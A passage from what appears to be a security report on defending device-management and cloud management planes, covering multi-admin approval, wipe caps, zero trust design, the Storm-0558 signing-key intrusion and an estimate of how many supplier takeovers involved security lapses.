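The 99% reduction applies to an attacker who steals a session at a random moment and has to use it immediately. An attacker who stays on an eligible administrator's computer for a week can expect two activations, and can use either one. They may not have to wait for one, because they could request the role themselves with a plausible reason, then trick the administrator into completing the identity check.

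A one-hour activation also gives an attacker far more time than needed. At 100 commands a second, the supplier's console can wipe all 40,000 devices in under seven minutes. Shortening activations to ten minutes would still allow a complete wipe, and would make ordinary work difficult.

Just-in-time rights are more useful against old passwords, forgotten accounts and copied tokens, because a thief may fail the new identity check. They also make an intruder submit a request that somebody might notice. But a colleague who approves an administrator's request to "replace a lost phone" doesn't see which commands the administrator later sends, so the supplier also needs checks on the most dangerous commands.

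### The advice of March 2026

Three days after the attack on Stryker, Microsoft published advice on securing Intune. CISA endorsed it on 18 March and said the same principles apply to other companies' device-management software. Both recommend narrow administrative roles, phishing-resistant login and a second administrator's approval for high-impact changes such as wipes. Microsoft also recommends making roles time-limited and requiring administrators to log in again when they activate one or perform a sensitive operation.

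WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident* (2026), a notice for water utilities, explains the emphasis on access. Attackers increasingly prefer to use legitimate credentials because this is harder to detect. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* calls CISA's measures critical but objects that they concentrate on administrators' access and don't fully address the wider architecture. The objection is fair, because a second approval inside Intune would not protect customers from someone who had taken over the systems Microsoft uses to run Intune.

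### Approval by a second person

Intune's version of multi-party approval is called Multi Admin Approval. When an administrator orders a wipe, they must enter a reason, and Intune holds the command for review. A different administrator, from a designated group of approvers, can approve or reject it. After approval, the first administrator must select "Complete" before Intune sends the command. A request that nobody acts on expires after three days.

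Multi admin approval applies even to a Global Administrator, according to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*. It also covers commands that programs send through Intune's programming interface, so an attacker can't avoid it by writing a script. Companies have to turn it on separately for each type of change, including device wipes, scripts, apps and administrative roles.

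Before the Stryker attack, Microsoft Intune could already require approval for wipes. Petri's *Microsoft Intune Update Brings Smarter Controls and Multi-Admin Workflows* describes this feature as part of an earlier update, and Microsoft extended it to compliance and configuration policies in February 2026. CISA did not say in its alert whether Stryker had turned it on.

For the hypothetical supplier, the benefit depends on who can approve. If all 50 administrators can, an attacker needs two of their computers. At the same 1% risk per computer, that cuts the attacker's yearly chance from about 39% to

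1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> − 50 × 0.01 × 0.99<sup>49</sup> ≈ 9%.

If only five administrators can approve requests and the other 45 can only make them, the attacker needs one computer from each group. The chance of that is (1 − 0.99<sup>45</sup>) × (1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>), or about 1.8%. These figures assume independent break-ins. A phishing campaign that catches several colleagues would raise them, but an attacker who loses the first computer before gaining the second would fail.

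The approver also has to know what they are approving. Bybit's signers approved a malicious transfer because they all relied on the same compromised service. An approver at the supplier could phone the colleague who made the request and ask which devices it covers.

Scripts are harder to check because the approver may not understand the code. Microsoft has an AI agent that gives risk-based recommendations on Windows scripts. In April 2026, the company began previewing a feature that shows these recommendations beside the requests in Multi Admin Approval (Microsoft, *What's new*, 2026). This could help a careful approver, but an approver who accepts every recommendation adds little protection.

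### Caps, holds and delays

A supplier can also limit how many devices one command reaches. Microsoft's *Use bulk device actions* lists wiping among Intune's bulk actions, most of which work on up to 100 devices at a time. This limit slows down someone using the console by hand, but a program could send repeated batches and still reach every device within minutes.

A better limit applies to the number of devices wiped within a set period. Omnissa's *Wipe Protection* (2026) describes such a limit in Workspace ONE, another device-management product. In Omnissa's example, once more than ten devices have been wiped within 20 minutes, the system holds all further wipes and deletions and emails administrators, who can accept or reject the held commands.

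If the hypothetical supplier set one such threshold for its whole platform, an attacker could wipe roughly ten devices before the hold began. Separate thresholds for its 400 customers would be much weaker, because the attacker could wipe about ten devices at each, or about 4,000 in all. The supplier could use both kinds, and temporarily raise a customer's threshold when that customer replaces all its laptops.

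Omnissa's instructions don't require a second person to release the held commands. By default, three types of administrator can open the page for releasing them, so an intruder with one of those accounts might be able to approve the malicious wipes. The hold would still slow the attack and send an alarm. To make it more than a delay, the supplier would have to let only people who can't order wipes release commands or change the threshold.

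VMware, which previously owned Workspace ONE, let companies set a high limit for harmless commands, such as asking devices to report their status, and a low one for wipes. The device-management company SOTI lets customers set limits on bulk actions by role, group or user, according to SOTI's *The Stryker Microsoft Intune Attack*.

A cap on wipes doesn't limit other commands that can disable a device. In November 2026, Microsoft made it possible to assign a Windows script to Intune's built-in "All Devices" group (Microsoft, 2026). A company can use this to run the same repair everywhere, but an attacker could use it to distribute a script that deletes files. Such scripts need their own approval rule, and preferably a staged release.

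Microsoft's remote lock for Windows devices, now in preview, presents a similar problem. It signs users out and stays in place after a restart. Help Net Security reports that a local password can't remove the lock, because the instruction to unlock has to come through Intune. An administrator creates a lock profile, assigns it to a group, and then locks a device by adding it to that group. Requiring approval for the profile may therefore not stop someone from later adding thousands of devices to the group. Microsoft's approval rule for configuration policies covers those made in its "settings catalog", but the lock uses a custom profile, so a company should test whether the rule applies at all.

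The same lock could make it easier to delay wipes. If an employee loses a laptop, the supplier could lock it immediately and wait a day before erasing it. The lock doesn't prevent someone from starting the laptop from a USB drive, so the disk must be encrypted. During the delay, an alarm should reach people who can cancel the wipe from outside the console, or an attacker may cancel the alarm first. A mistaken lock is much easier to reverse than a wipe, provided the management service still works.

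### When one role can defeat the approval rule

Intune checks that two accounts take part, but one person may control both. Approvers belong to an ordinary security group, and anyone who can add members may be able to add a second account of their own. An attacker with a Global Administrator account could probably create another account, add it to the approvers' group and use it to approve their own wipe request. This is a realistic concern because Stryker's attackers created a new Global Administrator, according to the unnamed source quoted by BleepingComputer.

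Recast Software, which sells tools for managing Microsoft systems, recommends making the approvers' group "role-assignable", which restricts who can edit it. But Microsoft's *Configure PIM for Groups settings* lists Privileged Role Administrators and Global Administrators among those who can manage such groups, so the accounts with the broadest rights remain a problem. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* warns that putting the wrong accounts in the approvers' group can lead to unauthorised scripts and apps.

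An attacker might instead change the approval policy itself, because an Intune Administrator can create, edit and delete these policies. Microsoft offers a separate policy that requires approval for those changes too. Without it, a company that requires approval for wipes may still let one account remove that requirement.

The company also has to protect changes to administrative roles, which can cause a deadlock. If it turns on that protection before giving the approvers their permissions, it may need their approval to grant those permissions, which they can't yet give. Microsoft's solution is to delete the role policy, wait three to five minutes and correct the permissions. An attacker who could do the same with one account could remove the safeguard in a few minutes, so companies should test whether deleting the policy requires a second person.

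Just-in-time systems have the same weakness. A Privileged Role Administrator can change the rules for activating Entra roles, including whether activation requires approval. An Owner or User Access Administrator can change the rules for resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing platform, according to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*. A supplier that treats accounts with these roles as ordinary administrative accounts leaves an easy way around its most important checks.

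The hypothetical supplier could store the list of approvers and the approval rules on a separate system that no console administrator could change alone. Its signing service would sign a bulk wipe only after that system had confirmed two approvals. A flaw in the signing service could still defeat this protection.

### What approval costs in an emergency

CISA acknowledges that a second approval delays configuration changes. Intune lengthens the delay by not notifying approvers of new requests, so Microsoft advises administrators with urgent requests to contact them directly. If the approver is asleep and takes 30 minutes to answer the phone, a stolen laptop remains usable during that time. A large supplier can avoid much of this delay by having one requester and one approver on duty at all times.

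Mistakes in setting up the approvers' group may go unnoticed until the company needs an approver. Intune accepts only a security group. If the company chooses an email distribution list, the assignment fails without a warning and may leave the company with no working approvers. The group also needs its own Intune role, or Intune periodically removes its members.

Approval can also slow defenders during an attack. Once a company requires approval for role changes, staff need a second administrator to remove an intruder's Intune role. They can still try to disable the intruder's account in Entra ID, so the supplier should let one person suspend an administrator immediately and require two people to restore the account. A similar rule would suit bulk device commands, with one person able to stop a command and two needed to start it.

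Microsoft recommends a break-glass path for urgent changes, with a review afterwards. A later review can't prevent a mass wipe, so emergency access shouldn't automatically bypass the cap on destructive commands. The supplier could let one person use emergency access to restore devices or revoke access, but still require two people to erase thousands of machines.

The case for these measures rests mostly on how attacks work. Neither CISA's alert nor Microsoft's March advice includes figures on how many attacks approval has stopped, how many permanent rights companies still have, or how much time administrators lose in emergencies. A supplier can measure some of this itself by counting each month the accounts and keys that still have permanent rights, and by running an unannounced night-time drill to time how long a request takes to reach an approver. In the same drill, one administrator could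 use every role they can activate to try to wipe more test devices than the cap allows.

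## What does zero trust add, and what does it come to depend on?

A supplier that requires a second person's approval for wipes still has to decide who can open the console. With zero trust, software makes that decision for each session and can revoke access during it. Engineers who use this approach assume that an attacker is already inside the network, so they trust a computer at head office no more than one in a café.

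*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes how the parts of a zero trust system fit together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as SP 800-207, and CISA refers federal agencies to it. The idea goes back at least to 2004, when the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the weaknesses of relying on a single barrier around a large network. John Kindervag later coined the name at the research company Forrester.

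### The engine, the administrator and the enforcement point

The policy engine is the software that decides whether to grant a request. The policy administrator, also software, carries out the decision by opening or closing a connection. The policy enforcement point stands between the user and the system they want to reach, and admits or refuses traffic as the policy administrator instructs. It may be a gateway in front of the system, often paired with an agent (a small program on the user's computer), or a web portal.

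Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to the departure area of an airport, where everyone has passed through security and counts as trusted. An enforcement point can't apply rules to what happens behind it, so designers try to place it close to the system it protects and keep as little as possible in the trusted area.

### One request, from laptop to console

Suppose an administrator at the hypothetical supplier wants to open the management console to update one customer's 100 devices. The agent on her privileged access workstation (PAW) intercepts the connection and sends a request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine can draw on several kinds of evidence.

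| Evidence | What the engine might check |
|---|---|
| The request | Which system she wants to reach, and which program is asking |
| Identity records | Whether her account is current, how she proved her identity, and whether she holds a just-in-time right |
| Device records | Whether the PAW is registered, and whether its software, security updates and location match what the supplier expects |
| The console's requirements | Whether she meets fixed conditions, such as multi-factor login and no connections from abroad |
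| Threat reports | Whether the PAW has contacted addresses linked to malware |
| Past behaviour | Whether she normally works at this hour and on this scale |

The supplier can require every check to pass, or combine the checks into a score that has to reach a threshold. A score is more flexible, because the engine can respond to a low one by letting the administrator read data but not change it. For a console that can wipe devices, requiring every check to pass is probably safer, because an unregistered computer is then refused however well the request does on the other checks.

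If the request passes, the policy administrator gives the agent and the gateway what they need to set up an encrypted connection, such as a network address and a session key. The engine logs the decision.

Twenty minutes later, the supplier's monitoring system reports an unapproved program on the PAW, and the engine applies its rules again. The policy administrator can then pause the session until the human administrator proves her identity again, or tell the gateway to cut the connection. In this case the supplier should have the gateway cut the connection, because a new login wouldn't make an infected machine safe.

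This protection depends on how quickly the report arrives. A device check every 15 minutes could come too late to stop a mass wipe, which the supplier's console completes in under seven minutes. A web portal with no agent offers even weaker protection, because it may be able to check a computer only when the computer connects.

An attacker may also work through a PAW that appears healthy. Rose and colleagues suggest comparing each request with the user's recent history. In their example, the system sends an alert when a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day opens more than 100. The supplier could watch for unusual numbers of wipes in the same way, but a gateway that only carries an encrypted connection to the console can't read the commands inside it. The console would have to query the policy engine before each large batch.

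Brian Soby, chief technology officer of the security company AppOmni, makes a similar point in Help Net Security's *Where NSA zero trust guidance aligns with enterprise reality* (2026). "The attacks that are winning right now are post-auth," he said, meaning they happen after login. He thinks many organisations rely too heavily on products that control only network access.

### Compared with a trusted management segment

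Once inside Viasat's "trusted management segment", the intruder moved to other management servers. A zero-trust design would have required a separate access decision for each server, and the device check should have rejected a computer unknown to the company. An intruder who controlled an administrator's workstation could still have reached whatever that administrator was allowed to reach.

A company can combine zero trust with isolation by putting an enforcement point in front of an isolated management network. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to mix old and new designs indefinitely.

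CISA's directive BOD 23-02 accepts an enforcement point, such as an access proxy, as one way to comply because someone connecting from outside can't reach the management interface until the enforcement point lets them through. CISA's diagrams show small segments of the management network behind the enforcement point, so an intruder who got past it should be able to reach fewer devices.

Google applied similar thinking to individual changes in a programme called Zero Touch Prod, which it had described publicly by 2020. Engineers were supposed to change live systems only through automation, a tool that checked each change first, or emergency access that left a record for auditors. Such a tool can inspect commands that a network gateway can't. It could block a command to restart every server at once, whether it came from an attacker or from an engineer's mistake. But anyone who can rewrite the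 tool's rules can remove that protection.

### A new management plane

In a zero trust architecture, the policy engine, the policy administrator and the service that checks identities together form another management plane that controls access to the one they protect. An attacker who can edit the policy engine's rules can give their own computer access to every system the engine protects.

Rose and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that an administrator with access to the rules could change them without authorisation or make a damaging mistake, and that a compromised policy administrator could open connections that the rules forbid. An attacker who stole the stored rules would also learn which accounts are most worth compromising. Automated tools that help run the system may log in with only an API key, and an attacker might trick such a tool into granting access.

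If every connection needs approval from the policy administrator, an outage there can also stop the whole company from working. Running copies in several places helps, but a hosting company could still take the service offline by mistake. The supplier's emergency access therefore also has to work without the policy engine.

Much of the evidence comes from the identity provider, the service that checks logins and issues session tokens. NIST's later practical guide, SP 1800-35, focuses on designs that base access mainly on identity, according to *Everything you need to know about NIST's new guidance*. In these designs, an attacker who controls the identity provider can pass most of the checks.

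An attacker who can issue false tokens could also get around the hypothetical supplier's approval rule, which is meant to force an attacker to take over two administrators' computers. The attacker could pose as both the person requesting a wipe and the person approving it, without taking over either computer.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group, which investigators link to the Chinese government, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts.

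When somebody logs in to a Microsoft account, the identity system issues a token and signs it with a secret key. The email service, Exchange Online, checked the signature but not whether Microsoft had issued the token. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key, so it could forge tokens and didn't need the victims' passwords, phones or computers.

The key should have stopped working by then. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company still replaced the keys for its consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

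The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had created a single place where their software could find the current keys for both consumer and business accounts, but it did not adequately update the software that had to tell the two apart. As a result, a consumer key could open government and company mailboxes, and Storm-0558 could reach essentially any Exchange Online account.

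The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June its security staff noticed unusual access to email, and the next day a rule they had written, named "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers paying for a premium service. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. On its early advice, the UK's NCSC spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be irrelevant. Microsoft realised on 26 June that the attackers were forging tokens. By 3 July it had revoked the key used to forge them and fixed the flaw that let the key open business accounts.

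Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer that could break its encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct its public statement until March 2024.

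When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still didn't know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key, and it lacked the logs to find out. The company suspected a link to the group's 2021 intrusion into its corporate network through an engineer's compromised computer, but had no direct evidence. It was also unclear whether the group had taken other keys.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The key could have given the group access to other applications that trusted Microsoft's tokens, though Microsoft was confident that the group had accessed only email. Nobody has shown that the key could have been used to send commands to customers' devices. The case is still a warning for suppliers, because one stolen key got the group past the login checks of 22 organisations and could have opened accounts at many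 more.

### Limiting what a stolen key can do

The Board says that at least one major cloud company already uses each of the protections it recommends, which shows that they are practical. It also believes that each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the Microsoft intrusion, but this is an expert judgement, since nobody can rerun the attack.

A hardware security module stores a key and signs with it without releasing it. An attacker who breaks into the signing service may still be able to request signatures, but can't take the key and keep signing after being shut out. The Board accepts that these modules may not suit the very largest systems, but it still wants companies to store keys in isolation and release them as little as possible.

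Replacing keys automatically, for example every month, limits how long a stolen copy works. Storm-0558 used a key that was about seven years old. Short-lived tokens help against someone who steals a token, but a thief with the signing key can make new ones.

Google went further after Chinese hackers broke into its systems in 2009. Wherever possible, it now records each token in a database when issuing it and checks for that record when the token is used. A forged token has no record, so the check catches it even if its signature is valid. But the database is one more system that has to keep running, and the method doesn't work for outside companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

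Suppliers can also limit what each key covers. AWS derives narrowly scoped signing keys, and each signature authorises only one specific action. If the hypothetical supplier used a separate key for each of its 400 customers, a thief with one key could command 100 devices instead of 40,000. Any master key used to create the others would need stronger protection.

Rose and colleagues recommend that only designated or dedicated administrator accounts be able to reach the access rules and security records. The supplier could go further and give its 50 administrators a separate identity provider with its own signing keys, so that a break-in at the customer portal's login service wouldn't give an attacker access to the console. It would then have to maintain two staff lists and remove departing employees from both.

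Such a separation can fail. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and businesses, but Exchange Online accepted the wrong one. The supplier should therefore regularly test that the console rejects a genuine token from the customer portal.

Independent logs can reveal a forgery that the identity provider has missed, as the State Department's did. The Board wants cloud companies to record every access to their signing keys, and to keep those records for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. It also wants customers to receive logs of access to their data at no extra charge, with at least six months of history. Customers would still have to read these logs, and the Board heard that few organisations did any detailed analysis of the log that exposed Storm-0558 and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

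The supplier can send its logs to a system that the identity provider's administrators can't alter. It can then compare the console's record of sessions with the identity provider's record of logins. A session with no matching login suggests a forged token and should trigger an alarm.

### Recent guidance and progress

NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) divides the US defence department's zero-trust strategy into 152 activities across five phases. An organisation needs to complete 91 of them to reach the "target" level, according to NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026). The organisation starts by finding out what devices, users, applications and data it has. NSA (2026) released guidance on the next two phases, which have 77 activities between them, on 30 January. By late May it had not published guidance on the two advanced phases, according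 to its announcement of a website for the series (NSA, 2026).

CISA's June 2026 guide covers secure access service edge (SASE), which combines network connections and security checks in one service, usually run from the cloud. *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the guide explains how agencies can use SASE to replace an older design built around guarded internet gateways. The guide is part of the "Journey to Zero Trust" series, according to *CISA Issues Zero Trust Guide Supporting TIC 3.0 Adoption* (Jamison, 2026). An agency that buys SASE also depends on the vendor's management plane, since whoever controls that plane may be able to change the access rules of many customers.

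NIST publishes results from demonstrations of several zero-trust designs alongside its practical guide. These demonstrations can show that products work together as intended, but not how often real attackers get past them.

GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 22 US civilian agencies. Almost all had zero-trust plans, but by August 2026 only five had fully addressed the guidance that the auditors checked. The other 17 cited reasons including shortages of staff and money. These figures measure the quality of agencies' plans, and an agency with a complete plan may still have an old signing key in use.

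## How often did takeovers come from lapses in these measures?

A lapse means that a recognised protective measure was absent, misconfigured or bypassed at the time of a breach. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many management-plane takeovers involved a lapse, so the count below is this report's own. Of the 14 cases, five had a documented lapse and seven more may have had one, which puts the share between 36% and 86%.

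### How the count works

A case qualifies if attackers got into a system that a supplier, hosting company or managed-service provider uses to command or configure many customers' systems. The company, its investigators or a government must also have described what happened.

The measures are the ones described so far, from separate management networks to zero trust, plus the password and key handling they all rely on. A software flaw alone doesn't count as a lapse. If it did, any login that attackers defeated with an unknown flaw would count as "bypassed", and almost every break-in would involve a lapse by definition.

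Each case gets one of four verdicts:

- Lapse documented: the company or an official investigator has said that a measure was missing or had failed, and that this contributed to the attack.
- Lapse probable: the known facts point to a lapse, but the company is unsure of the cause or hasn't described it as a failure.
- No lapse shown: investigators found a different cause, such as a software flaw.
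- Unknown: nobody has published enough to tell.

### The cases

Earlier sections covered nine of the cases, and five are new. In 2020, attackers used the software company SolarWinds to reach its customers. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *The Multiplier Effect* cites this as a supply-chain attack, in which attackers add malware to a supplier's legitimate software.

In August 2023, attackers used the central administration systems of CloudNordic, a Danish hosting company, to encrypt all its servers and backups, according to SecurityWeek's *Hosting Provider CloudNordic Loses All Customer Data in Ransomware Attack*. The company lost most of its customers' data. Its "best estimate", in a notice reproduced by LowEndBox, is that some servers were already infected when staff moved them to a new data centre and wired them to the network used to manage all its servers.

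In autumn 2023 an intruder broke into the support system of Okta, which runs login services for other companies, and read files belonging to 134 customers. The intruder used session tokens from those files to take over five customers' sessions. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) traces the break-in to a service account whose password was stored in an employee's personal Google account.

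According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached ConnectWise, compromised customer ScreenConnect instances*, ConnectWise announced in 2025 that a suspected state-backed attacker had affected a "very small number" of customers of ScreenConnect, its remote-support tool, but the company did not explain how. SecurityWeek's *ConnectWise Discloses Suspected State-Sponsored Hack* reports that an attacker can exploit the suspected software flaw only with the server's secret keys, and obtaining those would normally require an earlier break-in.

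In September 2025, the firewall maker SonicWall found that somebody was downloading customers' settings files from its cloud backup service. According to CISA's *SonicWall Releases Advisory for Customers after Security Incident* (2025), the company first reported brute-force attempts (rapid, repeated guessing) on its customer portal. But its closing statement, *Cloud Backup Security Incident Investigation Complete and Strengthened Cyber Resilience*, mentions only "an API call".

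| Case | What went wrong | Measure concerned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Attackers added malware to legitimate software | Not established | Unknown |
| Verkada, 2021 | A support server holding administrator credentials was open to the internet | Isolation of the management interface | Lapse documented |
| Kaseya, 2021 | The management software had flaws | None identified | No lapse shown |
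| Viasat, 2022 | A VPN appliance was misconfigured | Isolation of the management network | Lapse documented |
| JumpCloud, 2023 | Developers had access to long-lived credentials | Just-in-time rights | Lapse documented |
| Storm-0558, 2023 (borderline) | Microsoft had not retired an old signing key | Replacement of keys | Lapse documented |
| CloudNordic, 2023 | Staff connected infected servers to the management network | Isolation of the management network | Lapse probable |
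| Okta's support system, 2023 (borderline) | A personal Google account held a service account's password | Control of staff computers and passwords | Lapse probable |
| Mobile Guardian, April 2024 (borderline) | The company managed passwords poorly | Handling of passwords | Lapse documented |
| Mobile Guardian, August 2024 | The system had a new software flaw | None identified | No lapse shown |
| BeyondTrust, 2024 | One key worked on two cloud accounts | Separation of management from the service | Lapse probable |
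| Safe{Wallet}, 2025 | A developer with high-level access downloaded a malicious project | Privileged access workstation | Lapse probable |
| ConnectWise, 2025 | The company has not explained the break-in | Not established | Unknown |
| SonicWall cloud backup, 2025 (borderline) | Attackers used an API in a way the company has not explained | Not established | Unknown |

The table has no case from 2026. The attack on Stryker that year doesn't qualify because it went through Stryker's own account with Microsoft. If it did qualify, its verdict would be "unknown", because neither Stryker nor CISA has said whether Stryker required a second person to approve wipes.

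### The result

| What the share includes | Cases out of 14 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Documented lapses | 5 | 36% |
| Documented and probable lapses | 9 | 64% |
| Documented and probable lapses, and unknown cases | 12 | 86% |

The lowest figure assumes that none of the doubtful cases involved a lapse, and the highest assumes that all of them did. The middle figure is probably the most useful, though it assumes that the three unexplained cases involved no lapse.

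Weak handling of credentials was the most common problem, appearing in five of the nine documented or probable cases: JumpCloud, Storm-0558, Okta, BeyondTrust and Mobile Guardian's April breach. Three others, Verkada, Viasat and CloudNordic, involved a management system that was easier to reach than it should have been. The ninth, Safe{Wallet}, began on a developer's computer. These categories overlap, since JumpCloud's attackers also started on an engineer's computer and Verkada's exposed server held credentials.

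### How much the result depends on judgement

Four cases only partly fit the rule for inclusion. Singapore's Ministry of Education said the Mobile Guardian portal that attackers entered in April 2024 could not change pupils' devices. Storm-0558 is known to have read email but not to have controlled any customer's systems. SonicWall's attackers copied settings but are not known to have changed any. Okta's support system was not its main management console, but Krebs on Security (2023) reports that attackers could have used the stolen tokens to change customers' accounts, for example by adding authorised users. Without these four cases, the range is 30% to 80% (three to eight of ten cases).

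Some verdicts are also debatable. CloudNordic and Okta both described practices they should not have allowed, but were less certain how the attackers got in. TechTarget's *CloudNordic loses most customer data after ransomware attack* presents CloudNordic's explanation as an inference, and Bradbury calls the employee's Google account or personal device the "most likely" source of the leak. Counting both as documented would raise the bottom of the range from 36% to 50%.

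In the Kaseya attack, the attackers could reach their victims' management servers from the internet. The providers may not have been able to take these servers off the internet without redesigning the service, because the servers had to communicate with computers at many small businesses. A strict reviewer might still count the exposure as a failure of isolation, which would raise the top of the range to 93%.

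The SonicWall verdict could change in the other direction. SC Media reports that one customer, Marquis Software Solutions, is suing SonicWall and blames a faulty code change to one of SonicWall's APIs. If Marquis is right and no other failure comes to light, the verdict would become "no lapse shown" and the top of the range would fall to 79%.

The result also depends on which cases are included, and at least two others might qualify. After an earlier breach, in January 2022, Okta stopped working with the contractor Sykes/Sitel and began directly managing every outside company's device that could access its support tools (Okta, 2022). That response suggests a probable lapse in the control of those devices. Sophos' *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers* describes ransomware that attackers spread through an unnamed managed-service provider's remote-management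 tool, probably by exploiting software flaws that were already public. That case would count as "no lapse shown" under the rules used here. Adding both cases gives a range of 31% to 81%.

None of these changes narrows the range much. The range is wide mainly because some companies have not explained their breaches or are unsure what caused them, and adding more cases of the same kind would not narrow it.

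### Would the missing measure have stopped the attack?

Even if a missing measure had been in place, the attackers might have got past it or found another way in. The verdicts show only that a lapse was present and probably contributed, so each case needs a separate judgement about what the measure would have achieved.

Verkada is the clearest case, because taking its exposed support server off the internet would have blocked the attackers' route. If Microsoft had retired its old signing key on time, the copy Storm-0558 stole would have been useless, although the group might have had another key.

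The Viasat case is harder to judge because the attacker also had a working credential. Fixing the VPN mistake might have kept the attacker out or only slowed the intrusion.

JumpCloud's Phan wrote that developers' access to static credentials "was a factor in this incident". The company is replacing them with short-lived credentials, though malware on an engineer's computer could still use each one until it expires.

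JumpCloud's new multi-party approval rule addresses the attack more directly because it covers the kind of data the attackers altered. Phan added that the company was working to tie this access to a request from the customer. The rule would still fail if an attacker could write to the database without going through the approval system.

Some measures would have reduced the damage without preventing the break-in. If CloudNordic had kept its infected servers off the management network, the attackers would still have controlled those servers, but probably not the systems that managed all the others. Okta has since introduced a feature that makes administrators log in again when their network changes. It would not have protected the support files, but it could have made the tokens inside them much harder to use.

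The same applies to attacks in which no lapse was shown. A limit on wipes could have saved most of the devices erased through Mobile Guardian, unless the flaw let the attacker switch the limit off. An approval rule inside Kaseya's software would have been less reliable, because the attackers could already run commands on the server that would have enforced it.

So 64% is not an estimate of the share of takeovers these measures would have prevented. That share could be lower, because some measures would have failed, or higher, because a limit on destructive commands might have contained attacks that began with a software flaw.

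### Why the count is not a failure rate

The count includes only suppliers that attackers had already breached, so it doesn't measure how often a particular lapse leads to a breach. That failure rate could be very different, and calculating it would require counting all suppliers with the lapse and how many of them were later breached.

Suppose the 14 cases are all the breaches among 1,000 suppliers in some period. Nine of the 14 had a lapse and five did not. If 640 of the 1,000 suppliers had the same lapse, attackers breached about 1.4% of suppliers both with and without it, so the lapse made no visible difference. If only 200 had it, the same 14 breaches mean that attackers breached 4.5% of suppliers with the lapse and about 0.6% of those without it, a risk roughly seven times as high.

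Lapses probably make takeovers more likely, given how the attacks work. An exposed server, for example, gives attackers an extra way in. But the count of takeovers that involved lapses can't show how large the effect is, because nobody has published how common each lapse is among suppliers in general.

The 14 cases are also not a random sample. Most became well known because they affected many people or a famous victim, such as the US Treasury. The attack on Sophos's unnamed provider would probably not have become public if the company that responded to it had not written about it. A pollster's margin of error would therefore be misleading here.

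The count also depends on which intrusions were detected. Okta's investigators missed the intruder's downloads for two weeks because the support system recorded them under a different type of log entry from the one the investigators were checking. They found the compromised account only after BeyondTrust, a customer under attack, gave them a suspicious IP address. A supplier with less observant customers may never learn of such an intrusion, so the worst-monitored companies could be missing from the count.

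The verdicts also depend on companies' own accounts, which may omit mistakes, especially when customers could sue. In July 2023 Phan wrote of "sophisticated and persistent adversaries" but didn't mention static credentials, which he acknowledged two months later. A count made that August would have put JumpCloud in a weaker category.

Early accounts can be wrong about the scale of an attack too. SonicWall first said the incident affected fewer than 5% of its firewalls. Three weeks later, it said the attackers had accessed the files of every customer who used the backup service. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) corrected the company's earlier account, adding that the intruder had also taken a report of support users' names and email addresses.

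Outside investigators provide some check, though a company that pays for an investigation usually also decides how much of it to publish. Okta hired the forensics company Stroz Friedberg, which found no malicious activity beyond what Okta had already identified. Okta made the report available to its customers and partners.

Hindsight, by contrast, inflates the count of takeovers attributed to lapses. After a breach, investigators examine a company closely and know which path the attacker took. Almost any large company has an old password or an overly broad permission somewhere along such a path. An investigator who inspected the same company a month earlier might have ranked that weakness low on a long list.

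### Evidence from beyond these cases

Two annual reports cover many more breaches. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* pools incidents from many contributing organisations, while Mandiant's *M-Trends* draws on attacks the company has investigated itself. Both sort breaches largely by the attackers' methods, such as stolen credentials, phishing or software flaws.

Those categories don't correspond to lapses. "Stolen credentials" could describe an attacker who found a password on an exposed server or one who deceived a careful administrator. A breach that began with a software flaw could have happened whether the company had isolated its management network or left its console on the open internet. The two reports also cover ordinary office computers and websites, so their percentages don't apply directly to suppliers' management planes.

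Inspections of organisations with no known breach are more useful for this question because they can show how common the lapses are in general. In one such inspection, CISA and the US Coast Guard searched the network of a critical infrastructure organisation for intruders, at its invitation (CISA and USCG, 2025). They found no intruders, but they found several of the weaknesses that contributed to the takeovers in the table.

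Many of the organisation's workstations had local administrator accounts with the same passwords, which never expired. Certain scripts on those machines stored the passwords in plain text, so anyone who could open the scripts could read them. With the organisation's permission, the team used one of the passwords to log in to a workstation as an administrator, then opened a remote session on another workstation. The problem affected only workstations, not servers.

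The organisation also had weak separation between its office network and the systems that control physical equipment. The team connected to a machine on the control network from an ordinary office computer, using a standard account, because restrictions that should have blocked the connection were misconfigured. Several computers served as bastion hosts (also called jump hosts) but lacked the stronger security settings and dedicated monitoring such machines need.

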